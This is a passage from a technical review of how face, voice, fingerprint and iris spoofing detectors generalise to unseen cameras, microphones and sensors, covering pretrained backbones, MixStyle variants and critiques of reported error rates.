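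Feng and colleagues conclude that pretraining without labels generally gives better detectors. Four of the five best networks learned without class labels, but Swin, which learned with them, came third, and MAE, which learned without them, was near the bottom. The five best averages are within 1.1 points of each other, with no measure of variation between runs. Two of the four results for another network, Data2vec, are identical to DeiT-base's, which looks like a copying error. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of pretrained network matters a great deal, but weak evidence for how the best networks rank.

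Adding FAS-Aug, PDA and the patch loss to DINOv2 with Registers raised the average AUC from 96.25% to 97.66%. AUC rose by almost three points on both Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU and by 0.6 points on CASIA-FASD, but fell by 0.5 points on MSU-MFSD. The results cover the three additions only in combination, so the share of the gain due to simulated artefacts is unknown.

The full system had an average HTER of 7.6%, with thresholds chosen on the test data. Its average AUC is the best of the image-only methods in the comparison, which supports the paper's claim to the state of the art, but three of those methods have a lower HTER. Its advantage is clearer when MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack are the only sources. In that setting, its HTER was 8.3% on CASIA-FASD and 12.1% on OULU-NPU, compared with 15.1% and 16.2% for DiffFAS, the earlier image-only method with the lowest average. A strong pretrained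 network may help most when the training data contain few cameras, because much of the variety then has to come from pretraining.

### Adapting CLIP

CLIP learned to match images with their captions. A face detector can use CLIP's image encoder alone as an ordinary backbone, or add the text encoder and compare a face with phrases that describe live and fake faces. FLIP (2023) and CFPL (2024) use text and have average HTERs of about 3.0% on MICO. I-FAS adds a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and reaches 1.3%.

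It is not clear how much of this success comes from language. Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, used only CLIP's image encoder and adapted it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

In this encoder, W has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. With *r* = 8, the narrow matrices together have 12,288. Adapting two matrices in each of the 12 layers requires 294,912 trainable numbers, and the final classifier brings the total to 295,938, compared with about 86 million in the encoder.

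This plain detector had an average HTER of 4.0%. Yusuf and colleagues then added a prediction task. The network receives a face image with 30% of its patches blanked out and predicts the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes for those patches from the complete image. With this task and two related losses, the average fell to 3.7%. HTER fell only on MSU-MFSD, the smallest of the four datasets, from 4.2% to 2.5%. It stayed the same on CASIA-FASD and rose slightly on the other two.

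FLIP's training data also included CelebA-Spoof, which gives it an advantage in a simple ranking. With the same extra dataset, the plain CLIP detector had an average HTER of 3.45% and the version with the prediction task had 2.35%, compared with 3.01% for FLIP. A detector can therefore reach about 3% without text. However, Yusuf and colleagues chose which version of the trained weights to keep using labelled development data from the target dataset, which would not be available for a truly unseen camera.

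Such choices can have a large effect. FoundPAD, a 2025 detector, is very similar to the plain detector from Yusuf and colleagues. It also adapts CLIP with LoRA and uses an image encoder of the same size, but its average HTER is 10.6%, more than six points higher. That gap is larger than the gain most papers in this field report for a new method. On MSU-MFSD, FoundPAD's error is 21.0%, against 4.2% for the plain detector. Rankings of the pretrained networks also differ between studies. Feng and colleagues, who fine-tuned all the weights, found DINOv2 slightly better than DINOv3, while Ibrahim and colleagues, who used LoRA, found DINOv3 better by 1.4 points of AUC. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested the two networks without fine-tuning, both had average HTERs above 22%, worse than the 17.4% of Fang and Damer's ordinary ResNet-18.

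### A detector that explains its verdict

Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to describe the evidence in an image and then give a verdict. They first trained it on 14,286 images from CelebA-Spoof, then rewarded it for correct verdicts and explanations that matched the image, as scored by a 32-billion-parameter model.

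| Model | CelebA-Spoof, error (%) | LCC-FASD, error (%) | MSU-MFSD, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 32.2 | 48.6 |
| CLIP | 9.8 | 28.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model, before the reward stage | 3.3 | 28.8 | 43.1 |
| Language model, after the reward stage | 3.5 | 27.3 | 40.9 |

The errors are HTERs, and none of the models were trained on LCC-FASD or MSU-MFSD. The language model did far better than CLIP on the dataset it was trained on, but about the same on the other two. Checking the explanations also helped little on LCC-FASD, where rewarding only the verdict and the answer's format gave an error of 27.0%. On MSU-MFSD, checking them lowered the error from 42.9% to 40.9%, but three runs of the complete method ranged from 40.4% to 42.7%.

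These errors are many times higher than CLIP's on MICO, although MSU-MFSD is a target in both tests. CelebA-Spoof's accidental link between direct camera images and attacks probably explains much of the difference, because a detector that relies on it will tend to reject bona fide faces in MSU-MFSD. Yu and Yu found that, before the reward stage, the model often rejected live faces and gave explanations that mentioned glare or print texture that was not in the picture, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Yusuf and colleagues showed that CelebA-Spoof can help when it is added to three other datasets and training is balanced across datasets and classes.

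### Error and cost

The table compares average HTERs on MICO. Most come from the comparisons by Feng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Yusuf and colleagues. Small gaps mean little because training data, thresholds and model selection differ between results.

| Method | Year | Backbone | Average HTER (%) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDG | 2019 | small convolutional network | 23.1 | dataset labels; an extra extractor and discriminator per source |
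| RFM | 2019 | convolutional network | 17.0 | dataset labels; trial updates |
| SSDG | 2020 | ResNet-18 | 11.3 | dataset labels; a domain classifier |
| D²AM | 2021 | convolutional network | 16.1 | trial updates; regrouping in every epoch |
| SSAN | 2022 | ResNet-18 | 9.8 | dataset labels; separate style and content streams |
| Ordinary training (Fang and Damer) | 2024 | ResNet-18 | 17.4 | none |
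| CF-PAD | 2024 | ResNet-18 | 11.6 | a second pass through the final classifier |
| GAC-FAS | 2024 | convolutional network | 6.5 | dataset labels; a gradient for each source |
| FoundPAD | 2025 | CLIP | 10.6 | large backbone, few trained weights |
| DINOFAS | 2026 | DINOv3 | 9.1 | large backbone; labels for the type of attack |
| Feng and colleagues | 2026 | DINOv2 with Registers | 7.6 | 87 million parameters, all trained |
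| CLIP with LoRA (Yusuf and colleagues) | 2026 | CLIP | 4.0 | about 86 million parameters, 0.3 million trained |
| The same with patch prediction | 2026 | CLIP | 3.7 | a second training stage |
| FLIP | 2023 | CLIP with text | 3.0 | 170 million parameters in training, 86 million in use; extra data |
| CFPL | 2024 | CLIP with text | 3.0 | 157 million parameters |
| I-FAS | 2025 | CLIP and a language model | 1.3 | 3.1 billion parameters |

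Fang and Damer's ordinary ResNet-18 has an average error lower than MADDG's and almost the same as RFM's. Some of the progress that papers attribute to domain generalisation therefore came from better networks and training settings. Domain generalisation methods still matter when the backbone stays the same, as the other ResNet-18 results show.

Most of the older methods add work only during training, and the phone runs a network of about 11 million parameters. A large backbone adds computation to every login. At four bytes per parameter, a ResNet-18 takes about 45 megabytes of memory, the DINOv2 detector 348 megabytes and I-FAS 12.4 gigabytes. I-FAS would suit a server better than a phone or a door lock. GAC-FAS has the best combination of low error and small size in the table.

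The large networks also do better on a target that differs more from the sources. When both were trained on OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD and MSU-MFSD, the CLIP detector with patch prediction had an HTER of 10.7% on CelebA-Spoof and CF-PAD had 23.5%. The CLIP detector's average HTER on MICO was much lower, at 3.7%.

### Does mixing still help a strong backbone?

Large networks are pretrained on images from many different cameras, so mixing the statistics of three small datasets may add little. CFPL mixes statistics with MixStyle's original formula and has low error, but it also learns text prompts and uses CLIP, so its result does not show how much the mixing helps.

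Class-guided mixing helped DINOFAS, but part of the gain only made up for losses caused by the rest of the system's design. An ordinary classifier on the same backbone had a slightly higher AUC than the complete system, at 94.8% against 94.4%. When Ibrahim and colleagues kept the mixing but removed other parts of the training method, the average HTER rose to between 13.3% and 14.2%, worse than the ordinary classifier's 10.9%. The mixing helped only with every other component in place, so it is hard to predict whether another detector would gain from it.

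A direct test would add class-guided mixing to an ordinary fine-tuned backbone, such as CLIP with LoRA, and change nothing else. None of the 2026 studies by Feng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Yusuf and colleagues includes this test.

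## Voice detectors on unseen microphones, rooms and codecs

An attacker can try to fool a voice login by secretly recording the victim and playing the recording into the system's microphone (a replay attack), or by using a text-to-speech or voice conversion program to generate synthetic speech in the victim's voice. Synthetic speech can also enter a phone line or an app without passing through a microphone. It is then not strictly a presentation attack, but researchers use similar detectors for both, and changes in capture conditions cause similar problems.

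MixStyle can imitate a microphone's effect on sound almost exactly, provided the statistics are computed separately for each frequency. But a loudspeaker changes sound in the same way, and its effect is part of the evidence of a replay attack.

### What a microphone does to a spectrogram

Many voice detectors work on a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other, usually on a logarithmic scale. The software makes it by cutting the recording into overlapping frames, commonly 20 to 100 milliseconds long, and measuring the strength of the sound at each frequency in each frame.

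Let X(t, f) be the sound that reaches the microphone in frame *t* at frequency *f*. Every microphone picks up some frequencies better than others, which its frequency response H(f) describes. If the response is fixed, the recording is:

Y(t, f) = H(f) · X(t, f)

log|Y(t, f)| = log|X(t, f)| + log|H(f)|

The last term is the same in every frame. The mean and standard deviation of each frequency band over time are therefore:

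μ_f(Y) = μ_f(X) + log|H(f)|

σ_f(Y) = σ_f(X)

A microphone that is 6 decibels weaker at 200 Hz lowers that row of the spectrogram by 6 decibels throughout and leaves its pattern over time unchanged. If the same sound passes through microphones A and B, and MixStyle blends the band statistics with weight λ, each band becomes:

log|X(t, f)| + λ·log|H_A(f)| + (1 − λ)·log|H_B(f)|

This is what a third microphone would record if its response lay between the other two microphones' responses at every frequency. As with images, the blend also takes on traits of the partner recording, including some of the average spectrum of another person's speech.

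The original MixStyle cannot do this at the input, because a spectrogram has only one channel and its mean over all positions measures overall loudness. A microphone that boosts the lower half of the frequency bands by 6 decibels and cuts the upper half by 6 leaves that mean unchanged, although the voice sounds quite different.

### Frequency-wise MixStyle

Frequency-wise MixStyle, or Freq-MixStyle, computes one mean and one standard deviation per frequency, averaging over all T time steps and all C channels:

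μ_f(x) = (1/CT) Σ_c Σ_t x_{c,f,t}

The standard deviation is computed the same way, and the rest of the mixing formula is unchanged from the original. The mixing matches a microphone's effect most closely at the input. After the first layer of filters, the microphone shifts each channel by a different amount, and statistics averaged over the channels capture only part of that variation.

The method comes from acoustic scene classification, in which a network identifies where a short clip was recorded, such as a tram or an airport. *Domain Generalization on Efficient Acoustic Scene Classification using Residual Normalization* (2021) observed that recording devices differ along the frequency axis. *Domain Generalization with Relaxed Instance Frequency-wise Normalization for Multi-device Acoustic Scene Classification* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training small classifiers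 to guess the device from different statistics. In audio, classifiers identified the device from frequency statistics at least as well as from channel statistics, whereas in the PACS images they identified the domain best from channel statistics.

They then trained a small convolutional network on clips from six devices and tested it on clips from those six and three others. The figures are percentages of correctly classified clips.

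| Method | Training devices | Unseen devices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| Original MixStyle | 70.5 | 57.6 |
| Frequency-wise MixStyle | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Relaxed frequency-wise normalisation | 75.4 | 70.8 |

Original MixStyle lowered accuracy on unseen devices by more than four points, while frequency-wise MixStyle raised it by nearly six. Kim and colleagues' own method did best. It normalises each frequency during both training and use, then averages the result with a version normalised across the whole spectrogram. Normalising only by frequency did worse, because frequency statistics also help to identify the scene. All three unseen devices were simulated, which may favour methods that assume a fixed response.

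Sound event detection, which marks when a dog barks or a door slams, has adopted the same technique. Acoustic scene classification still uses it too, for instance in *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation using a Device-Aware Teacher for Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification* (2025). The settings vary. *Data Efficient Acoustic Scene Classification using Teacher-Informed Confusing Class Instruction* (2024) mixes 40% of batches and sets α to 0.3, whereas the original MixStyle used 0.1.

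An alternative is to apply the impulse responses of real microphones to the training audio. *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation* (Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) does this with 66 measured responses, mostly from vintage microphones with a distinctive sound. The table shows accuracy on unseen devices, which are again simulated.

| Network and clip length | Ordinary training | Microphone responses | Freq-MixStyle | Both |
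|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-ResNet, 1 second | 48.3 | 52.9 | 57.9 | 59.3 |
| Small CP-ResNet, 1 second | 43.1 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 49.3 |
| PaSST, 1 second | 55.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| CP-ResNet, 10 seconds | 61.3 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| PaSST, 10 seconds | 74.3 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |

CP-ResNet is a small convolutional network trained from scratch. PaSST is a transformer with 85 million parameters, pretrained on YouTube clips from many different devices. On one-second clips, Freq-MixStyle improved CP-ResNet by almost ten points but PaSST by only two, and on ten-second clips it did not improve PaSST. This kind of direct test is missing for large face detectors, although the task here involves no attacks. CP-ResNet's greater robustness also came with lower accuracy on the main training device, which fell from 72.3% to 67.1% on ten-second clips with both methods.

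### Noise, reverberation and codecs

The derivation holds only if the response is fixed and short compared with a frame. It fails with background noise because noise adds to the sound before the logarithm is taken. Suppose a band has levels of 60, 40 and 20 decibels in three frames. Steady noise at 40 decibels changes these to about 60, 43 and 40. The two gaps were equal and are now about 17 and 3 decibels, and changing the mean and standard deviation cannot make equal gaps unequal.

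Reverberation breaks it in another way. In an ordinary room, echoes last several tenths of a second, so sound from one frame spills into many later frames.

Lossy codecs discard details that a listener is unlikely to notice, so their effect depends on the sound itself and changes from frame to frame. A traditional phone line also removes nearly everything above about 3.4 kHz. MixStyle can make those frequencies quieter in a full-range recording, but in a phone recording it can only amplify whatever faint noise the line left there. Training on speech that has passed through codecs addresses the problem more directly. *A Comprehensive Survey with Critical Analysis for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2024) found that this training improved detection on both of the parts it tested from ASVspoof 2021, a benchmark of synthetic speech under varied transmission conditions.

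### When the loudspeaker is the evidence

Replayed speech passes through three devices: the attacker's recorder, the attacker's loudspeaker and the system's own microphone. Ignoring rooms and noise, the two cases are:

bona fide: log|Y| = log|X| + log|H_mic|

replay: log|Y| = log|X| + log|H_rec| + log|H_speaker| + log|H_mic|

The attacker's devices add the same kind of term as the microphone, so a live voice through a poor microphone can have the same band means as a replayed voice through a good one. A detector that ignores these means will work better with new microphones but lose some of the evidence of replay. With random shuffling, frequency-wise MixStyle can also give a live voice the spectrum of a cheap loudspeaker while keeping its bona fide label, the same conflict as with printed faces. Mixing only within a class should protect the evidence, but the experiments above used scenes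 and do not show whether this works for replay.

Some evidence remains after band statistics change, including the echo of a second room and distortion from the loudspeaker. The amount depends on the equipment. The replay data described in *ASVspoof 2019* (2021) have three grades of playback device. The best is a perfect loudspeaker with a flat response, so its term in the formula is zero. An earlier overview of the same competition, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), describes the playback devices as non-linear, so a fixed frequency response does not fully capture their effect.

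### Changing only the recording device

Several detectors of synthetic speech had excellent results on the ASVspoof 2019 data but failed on other datasets. *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) examined how much of this failure came from the recording path. Speech researchers call that path a channel, a term unrelated to the channels of a feature map. All the bona fide speech in the training data came from one collection, VCTK, and the synthesis programs were also trained on it.

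They trained three detectors and tested them on attacks that were new in every case. The figures are EERs in per cent.

| Test data | LCNN | ResNet | ResNet-OC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 3.25 | 5.23 | 2.29 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 24.55 | 37.11 | 26.30 |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | 33.78 | 36.09 | 41.66 |
| ASVspoof 2019 with 12 simulated devices, average | 27.75 | 48.78 | 40.46 |

The last row is the most important because, unlike the MICO results for faces, it isolates one capture condition. Zhang and colleagues applied the responses of 12 recording devices to the ASVspoof 2019 test clips, without adding noise, echoes or codecs. The speakers, sentences and attacks were the same, yet ResNet-OC's error rose from 2.29% to 40.46%, which shows that a new device response alone can make a detector unreliable.

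In the score plots for the other two datasets, ResNet-OC still gave most attacks low scores, but its scores for bona fide speech also fell. At a fixed threshold, such a detector's main error would be rejecting genuine customers. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) tests each of more than 160 speech generators against several bona fide datasets separately, because a single pooled EER can hide differences between kinds of genuine speech.

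Zhang and colleagues then added copies of the training audio with 10 of the 12 device responses applied, and compared three ways of using them with ResNet-OC. Plain augmentation trains on the copies. Multi-task training adds a classifier that predicts the device, so the features keep device information. Adversarial training reverses that classifier's gradient to remove this information from the features, as SSDG does for faces.

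| Test data, EER (%) | Ordinary | Augmentation | Multi-task | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2.29 | 2.92 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| 10 devices used in training, average | 38.14 | 4.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Unseen device 11 | 54.98 | 3.58 | 4.59 | 3.78 |
| Unseen device 12 | 49.17 | 4.41 | 7.08 | 6.28 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 26.30 | 16.25 | 22.10 | 14.38 |
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | 41.66 | 30.51 | 28.85 | 27.07 |

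Adversarial training did best on both outside datasets, but plain augmentation accounts for roughly four fifths of its improvement there. Multi-task training has the opposite objective to adversarial training and still beat ordinary training by a wide margin, which also suggests that most of the benefit comes from the varied recordings. Plain augmentation did best on the two unseen devices. The 27% error on the 2020 data is still very high, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be due to the dataset's several languages and harder attacks.

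Removing information adversarially helped even less when the style of speech changed. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Countermeasures for New Mismatch Scenario*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on data that lacked some genres of speech, such as singing and recitation. The average EER across four tests was 8.4% with ordinary training, 8.3% with gradient reversal, 8.0% with meta-learning and 7.8% with both gradient reversal and meta-learning.

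### Three domains out of one dataset

Methods that align domains need more than one training domain. The organisers of ADD 2023, a fake-audio detection competition, supplied a single training set of 27,084 clips, while the test clips contained noise, echoes and background music. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) entered track 1.2 with SM-ASDG, which randomly divides the training data into three pseudo-domains (*Single domain generalization for audio deepfake detection*).

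SM-ASDG computes features with XLS-R, a large speech network from the wav2vec 2.0 family trained on unlabelled recordings in many languages. It keeps XLS-R fixed and trains a smaller convolutional network, LCNN, on the output. MixStyle sits after LCNN's first layer and uses the original formula. The microphone derivation does not apply to XLS-R's features because they are not frequency bands. Two losses similar to SSDG's hide the pseudo-domain of bona fide speech and pull bona fide clips together.

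SM-ASDG finished in the top five with a weighted EER of 23.17%, which combines two test rounds:

WEER = 0.4 · EER₁ + 0.6 · EER₂ = 0.4 · 24.06% + 0.6 · 22.59%

Applying the same weights to the paper's other results shows how the error fell as the team added components:

| System | Weighted EER (%) |
|---|---|
| LCNN on a mel spectrogram | 59.2 |
| LCNN on XLS-R features | 36.6 |
| XLS-R features, LCNN and domain losses | 38.0 |
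| with added noise and reverberation | 28.8 |
| with frequencies above 4 kHz removed as well | 27.7 |
| with equal loudness for both classes as well | 27.0 |
| with MixStyle as well (complete system) | 23.2 |

MixStyle lowered the EER by 3.9 points, adding noise and reverberation lowered it by 9.3, and XLS-R features lowered it by 22.6. The last figure somewhat overstates the benefit of XLS-R, because the starting EER of 59% is worse than guessing. Measured from 50%, the gain is 13 points, still more than three times MixStyle's. The paper reports single results without the spread between runs, and two of its tables give different second-round errors with only noise and reverberation added (29.24% and 27.96%).

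The pseudo-domains themselves probably achieved little. Random thirds of one dataset have the same distribution, so there are no real differences for a domain classifier to learn or for the extractor to remove. Xie and colleagues found that random splitting beat using the existing data partitions as domains by about ten points in weighted EER. But the domain losses with random splitting did no better than LCNN alone on the same features, so the existing partitions may have been harmful. For MixStyle, choosing partners across random thirds is nearly the same as shuffling the whole dataset.

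The loudness step removed a shortcut, since bona fide clips in the training set were louder than fake ones. Cutting out the silent parts was meant to discard more irrelevant data, but it raised the weighted error to 26.4%, probably because silence in synthetic speech also contains traces of how a program generated it.

*Robust AI-Synthesized Speech Detection Using Feature Decomposition Learning and Synthesizer Feature Augmentation* (2024) mixes features specific to each speech synthesiser rather than features of the recording conditions. Shuffling and blending these features improved detection of synthesisers missing from the training data.

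### How far pretrained speech models go

Later results cast more doubt on the need for style mixing. In *Domain-Adaptive Dual-Gating Mixture of Experts for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) list an ordinary detector that fine-tunes XLS-R on ASVspoof 2019. Its EERs on the two ADD 2023 rounds are 27.74% and 21.93%, which average 24.3% with the competition's weights. If the test sets are the same, this average is about one percentage point higher than SM-ASDG's, though the detector uses neither MixStyle nor ADD's own training data.

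Qin and colleagues improve this detector by selecting statistics instead of mixing them. Their network has five small normalisation layers, each with its own stored means and standard deviations, and a gate that chooses two of them for each recording. EER fell from 10.46% to 6.35% on In-the-Wild and from 7.47% to 4.42% on Fake-or-Real, two outside datasets. On ADD it fell to 23.85% and 21.61%. The number of layers per recording seems to have been chosen using results on the outside datasets, and other choices gave errors of up to 9.32% on Fake-or-Real, worse than the detector without these layers.

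A pretrained speech network is not enough on its own to make a detector work well on unseen data. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, Thani, Singh and Singh (2026) averaged wav2vec 2.0 features over each clip and trained a linear classifier on ASVspoof 2019. Its accuracy was 89.3% on that dataset and 52.0% on Fake-or-Real, barely better than guessing. Several transformations, some of which used unlabelled Fake-or-Real recordings, raised accuracy on Fake-or-Real to 62.7%, with an EER of 37.4%. The fine-tuned XLS-R detector trained on the same source had an EER of 7.47% on Fake-or-Real. The test splits differ, but the size of the gap suggests that fine-tuning and a stronger classifier account for much of the XLS-R detector's success.

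### New microphone arrays and rooms

A smart speaker usually has several microphones, and differences in timing and level between their signals help to locate a sound. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, studied how changing the microphone array affects replay detection. They used recordings from one room and three arrays in ReMASC, a dataset of real replay attacks in which several arrays recorded the same speech at the same time. Their detector learns to combine the microphone signals into one before detecting replay.

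A detector trained on one microphone worked better on another microphone in the same array than on one in a different array, where its EER often reached 50% or more. Using two, three or four microphones lowered the error when the training and test arrays matched but did not solve the problem of a new array. One array had a lower sampling rate than the others, and another had strong peaks at different frequencies in different microphones. A fixed frequency response explains these peaks well but cannot account for a change in microphone spacing, which alters the relation between the microphones' signals. Mixing band statistics would not simulate that change.

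Neri and Virtanen then fine-tuned the detectors on 30 seconds to 50 minutes of recordings from the new array. About ten minutes was enough to match a detector trained entirely on that array, whether the detector used one, two, three or four microphones. A company with a few known products could collect that much with little work. But the experiment used only one room, so ten minutes may not be enough for a new array in a new home.

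Unseen rooms also cause large errors. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) trained on three of ReMASC's four environments and tested on the remaining one, and its EER rose substantially, most of all for arrays with few microphones. Training on simulated rooms has had limited success. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) trained only on simulated recordings, and its best EER on a real array was 19.2% (95% confidence interval ±8.9 points), in an indoor lounge. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) set a similar task, with simulated replays for training and real rooms and loudspeakers for testing.

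### New devices compared with new generators

An attacker can also generate a voice and then play it through a loudspeaker, which adds a new device to a new generator. *EchoFake* (2025) provides such data, with 16 combinations of devices, rooms and distances for training and four new ones for testing. *ReplayFactor* (2026) reduced the EER on its test with unseen conditions from 11.86% to 3.05%. On a second dataset, in Chinese, it measured accuracy on replayed fake speech separately for each kind of change:

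| What is new in the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Speech generator | 96.95 |
| Devices | 83.00 |
| Generator and devices | 73.75 |

Here, a new device caused more than five times as many errors as a new generator, and the two together caused more errors than their separate counts added together.

In another study, the speech generator was the greater obstacle. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2026) tested four detectors on speech mixed with background sounds, either of which could be fake. When only the speech was fake, equal error rates (EERs) were between 2.9% and 9.6% for two sources of fake speech that also appeared in training. EERs were between 36.7% and 49.5% for SoulX-Podcast, a generator of podcast-style speech that did not appear in training. The two detectors built on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, did no better than the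 two smaller ones.

Ge and colleagues also removed one frequency band at a time from the test clips to see which bands the detectors relied on. For fake speech, the XLS-R detector depended most on frequencies below 0.8 kHz, and removing them raised its EER from 21.2% to 32.5%. A detector built on Whisper, a speech recognition network, depended most on the band from 7.2 to 8 kHz. For fake background sounds, all four detectors depended most on this same 7.2 to 8 kHz band. Removing it raised XLS-R's error from 9.5% to 26.2% and Whisper's from 8.3% to 27.2%.

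A traditional phone line removes the top band, and a small microphone may weaken the lowest one. The choice of pretrained network therefore affects which changes in capture conditions a detector can tolerate. Frequency-wise MixStyle could discourage a detector from relying on the average level of a vulnerable band, but it cannot restore evidence the phone line removed.

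## Fingerprint, iris and radio-transmitter detectors on unseen sensors

Fingerprint readers, iris cameras and radio receivers also alter what they record, and detectors trained on some devices often fail on others of the same kind. Direct tests of MixStyle on these sensors are hard to find, so the available results are for related methods only. The closest method for fingerprints is style transfer between readers, and the closest for irises is mixing images frequency by frequency. The radio method involves no mixing and is designed to separate the receiver's effect from the evidence the detector uses.

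### What changes between fingerprint readers

An attacker can cast a false fingerprint from gelatine, silicone or wood glue. *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Li and Ramachandra, 2023) describes a fraud on India's Aadhaar-enabled Payment System. Criminals copied ink fingerprints from registry papers, made polymer versions and withdrew the victims' money.

An optical fingerprint reader photographs the finger through glass, a capacitive one measures electrical charge, and an ultrasonic one records echoes. Even readers of the same type differ in contrast, noise and resolution. MixStyle could roughly imitate a change in contrast but not in resolution, because changing the mean and standard deviation of features does not change the spacing between ridges, which is about 8 pixels at 500 dots per inch and 16 at 1,000.

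*An Open Patch Generator based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023) reports results for a detector trained on one of the four optical readers in LivDet 2015, a competition dataset, and tested on another. Accuracy averaged 69.5% over the twelve pairs. Testing on the Digital Persona reader gave both the lowest accuracy, 52.4% after training on CrossMatch, and the highest, 87.5% after training on Green Bit, so the choice of training reader can matter a great deal.

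### Style transfer from a few target images

In *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Grosz, Chugh and Jain (2020) trained on three of these readers and tested on the fourth. They added two components to a basic detector, a small convolutional network that examines 96 × 96 pixel patches around minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork.

The first is the Universal Material Generator (UMG), a style transfer network that combines the ridge pattern of a patch from a training reader with the texture of a patch from the new reader, much as AdaIN gives a photograph the style of a painting. It uses 100 bona fide and 100 attack images recorded on the new reader to produce a much larger synthetic training set.

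The second is adversarial representation learning, a form of the adversarial alignment used for faces, with a domain classifier that tries to recognise the reader. The feature extractor trains to lower this loss:

L + 0.1 · Σₛ q(s) · log q(s)

L is the usual loss for telling bona fide fingerprints from attacks, and q(s) is the probability the domain classifier assigns to reader *s*. With three readers, the sum is lowest, at about −1.1, when each has a probability of one third. Gradient reversal, by contrast, also rewards features that make the classifier confidently wrong, which still contain information about the reader.

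The table shows the percentage of attacks detected when the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of bona fide fingerprints (the false detection rate). Each figure is an average over the four readers, with each serving as the target in turn.

| Method | Uses target images | New reader | New reader and new materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Adversarial learning | no | 39.8 | 35.4 |
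| Target images added to training | yes | 83.0 | 75.6 |
| Target images and adversarial learning | yes | 81.7 | 71.2 |
| UMG | yes | 88.4 | 78.8 |
| UMG and adversarial learning | yes | 92.9 | 87.9 |

The full method detected 87.86% of attacks when both the reader and the materials were new, but three quarters of its improvement over ordinary training came from adding the target images to the training set. Adversarial learning, the one addition that needs no target data, helped only when combined with UMG, perhaps because the synthetic images gave the network enough examples from every reader.

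The full method is therefore domain adaptation with labelled data, not domain generalisation. Grosz and colleagues consider the requirement reasonable, because a company can record fingerprints on a reader that it is about to install. The company still has to make false fingers and repeat the work for each new reader model. With more target data, the advantage of style transfer may disappear. When Biometrika was the new reader, simply adding 250 target images gave a detection rate of 95.3%, against 93.0% for the full method.

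Results differ widely between readers, which the averages don't show. With new materials, ordinary training detected 72.4% of attacks on Green Bit but only 4.5% on CrossMatch. Each reader's test set has 1,000 or 1,500 bona fide images, so a 0.2% false detection rate is only two or three images, and a few unusual fingers can greatly change the result.

Detection can be harder still when the unseen reader uses a different sensing technology. On LivDet 2017, which includes a thermal reader, the full method detected only 36.5% of attacks on the new reader, compared with 4.6% for ordinary training. Both methods also detected only about 40% of attacks on the readers they had trained on, so the new reader was only part of the difficulty.

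As with faces, style transfer between fingerprint readers can alter evidence of an attack along with the style. Earlier work used UMG to transfer texture between known attack materials to prepare a detector for unknown ones. A fingerprint's texture therefore reflects the material of a false finger as well as the reader.

### Fingerprint detectors without target images

*Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detector Using Global-Local Model* (2024) presents a detector that needs no target data. When trained on Green Bit images and tested on the thermal reader, the detector had an average error of 30.5%, about 20 percentage points lower than that of Fingerprint Spoof Buster, the patch detector that Grosz and colleagues built on.

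A more recent detector does much better between two other readers. In *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that existing detectors relied mainly on areas with clear ridges and neglected evidence elsewhere. Their network measures ridge clarity with 90 filters, each tuned to a different ridge direction, and passes unclear areas through extra layers. It also uses adversarial training, but to remove the ridge directions that identify the person, not traces of the reader.

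The results below are percentages of attacks detected on LivDet 2021 at a 1% false detection rate. PADRD-Net is an earlier detector from the same research group.

| Training reader → test reader | PADRD-Net, new reader | New network, new reader | New network, new reader and materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bit → Dermalog | 80.7 | 95.0 | 68.1 |
| Dermalog → Green Bit | 80.5 | 93.9 | 71.7 |

The share of missed attacks rises from 5–6% to about 30% when the materials are new as well. The materials account for only part of that increase, because the detector had more training data in the first test, where it trained on everything recorded with one reader. The improvement over PADRD-Net shows that a detector can work better on a new reader without any method for changing or removing style.

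### Near-infrared irises and printed lenses

An iris camera illuminates the eye with near-infrared light and records the texture of the iris. An attacker can hide that texture behind a contact lens with a printed pattern, either to avoid recognition or to impersonate someone. Cameras differ in focus, resolution and lighting, so a new camera changes both genuine and attack images. Outdoor light adds further variation. Printed patterns also differ between manufacturers, but a new pattern changes only the attack images.

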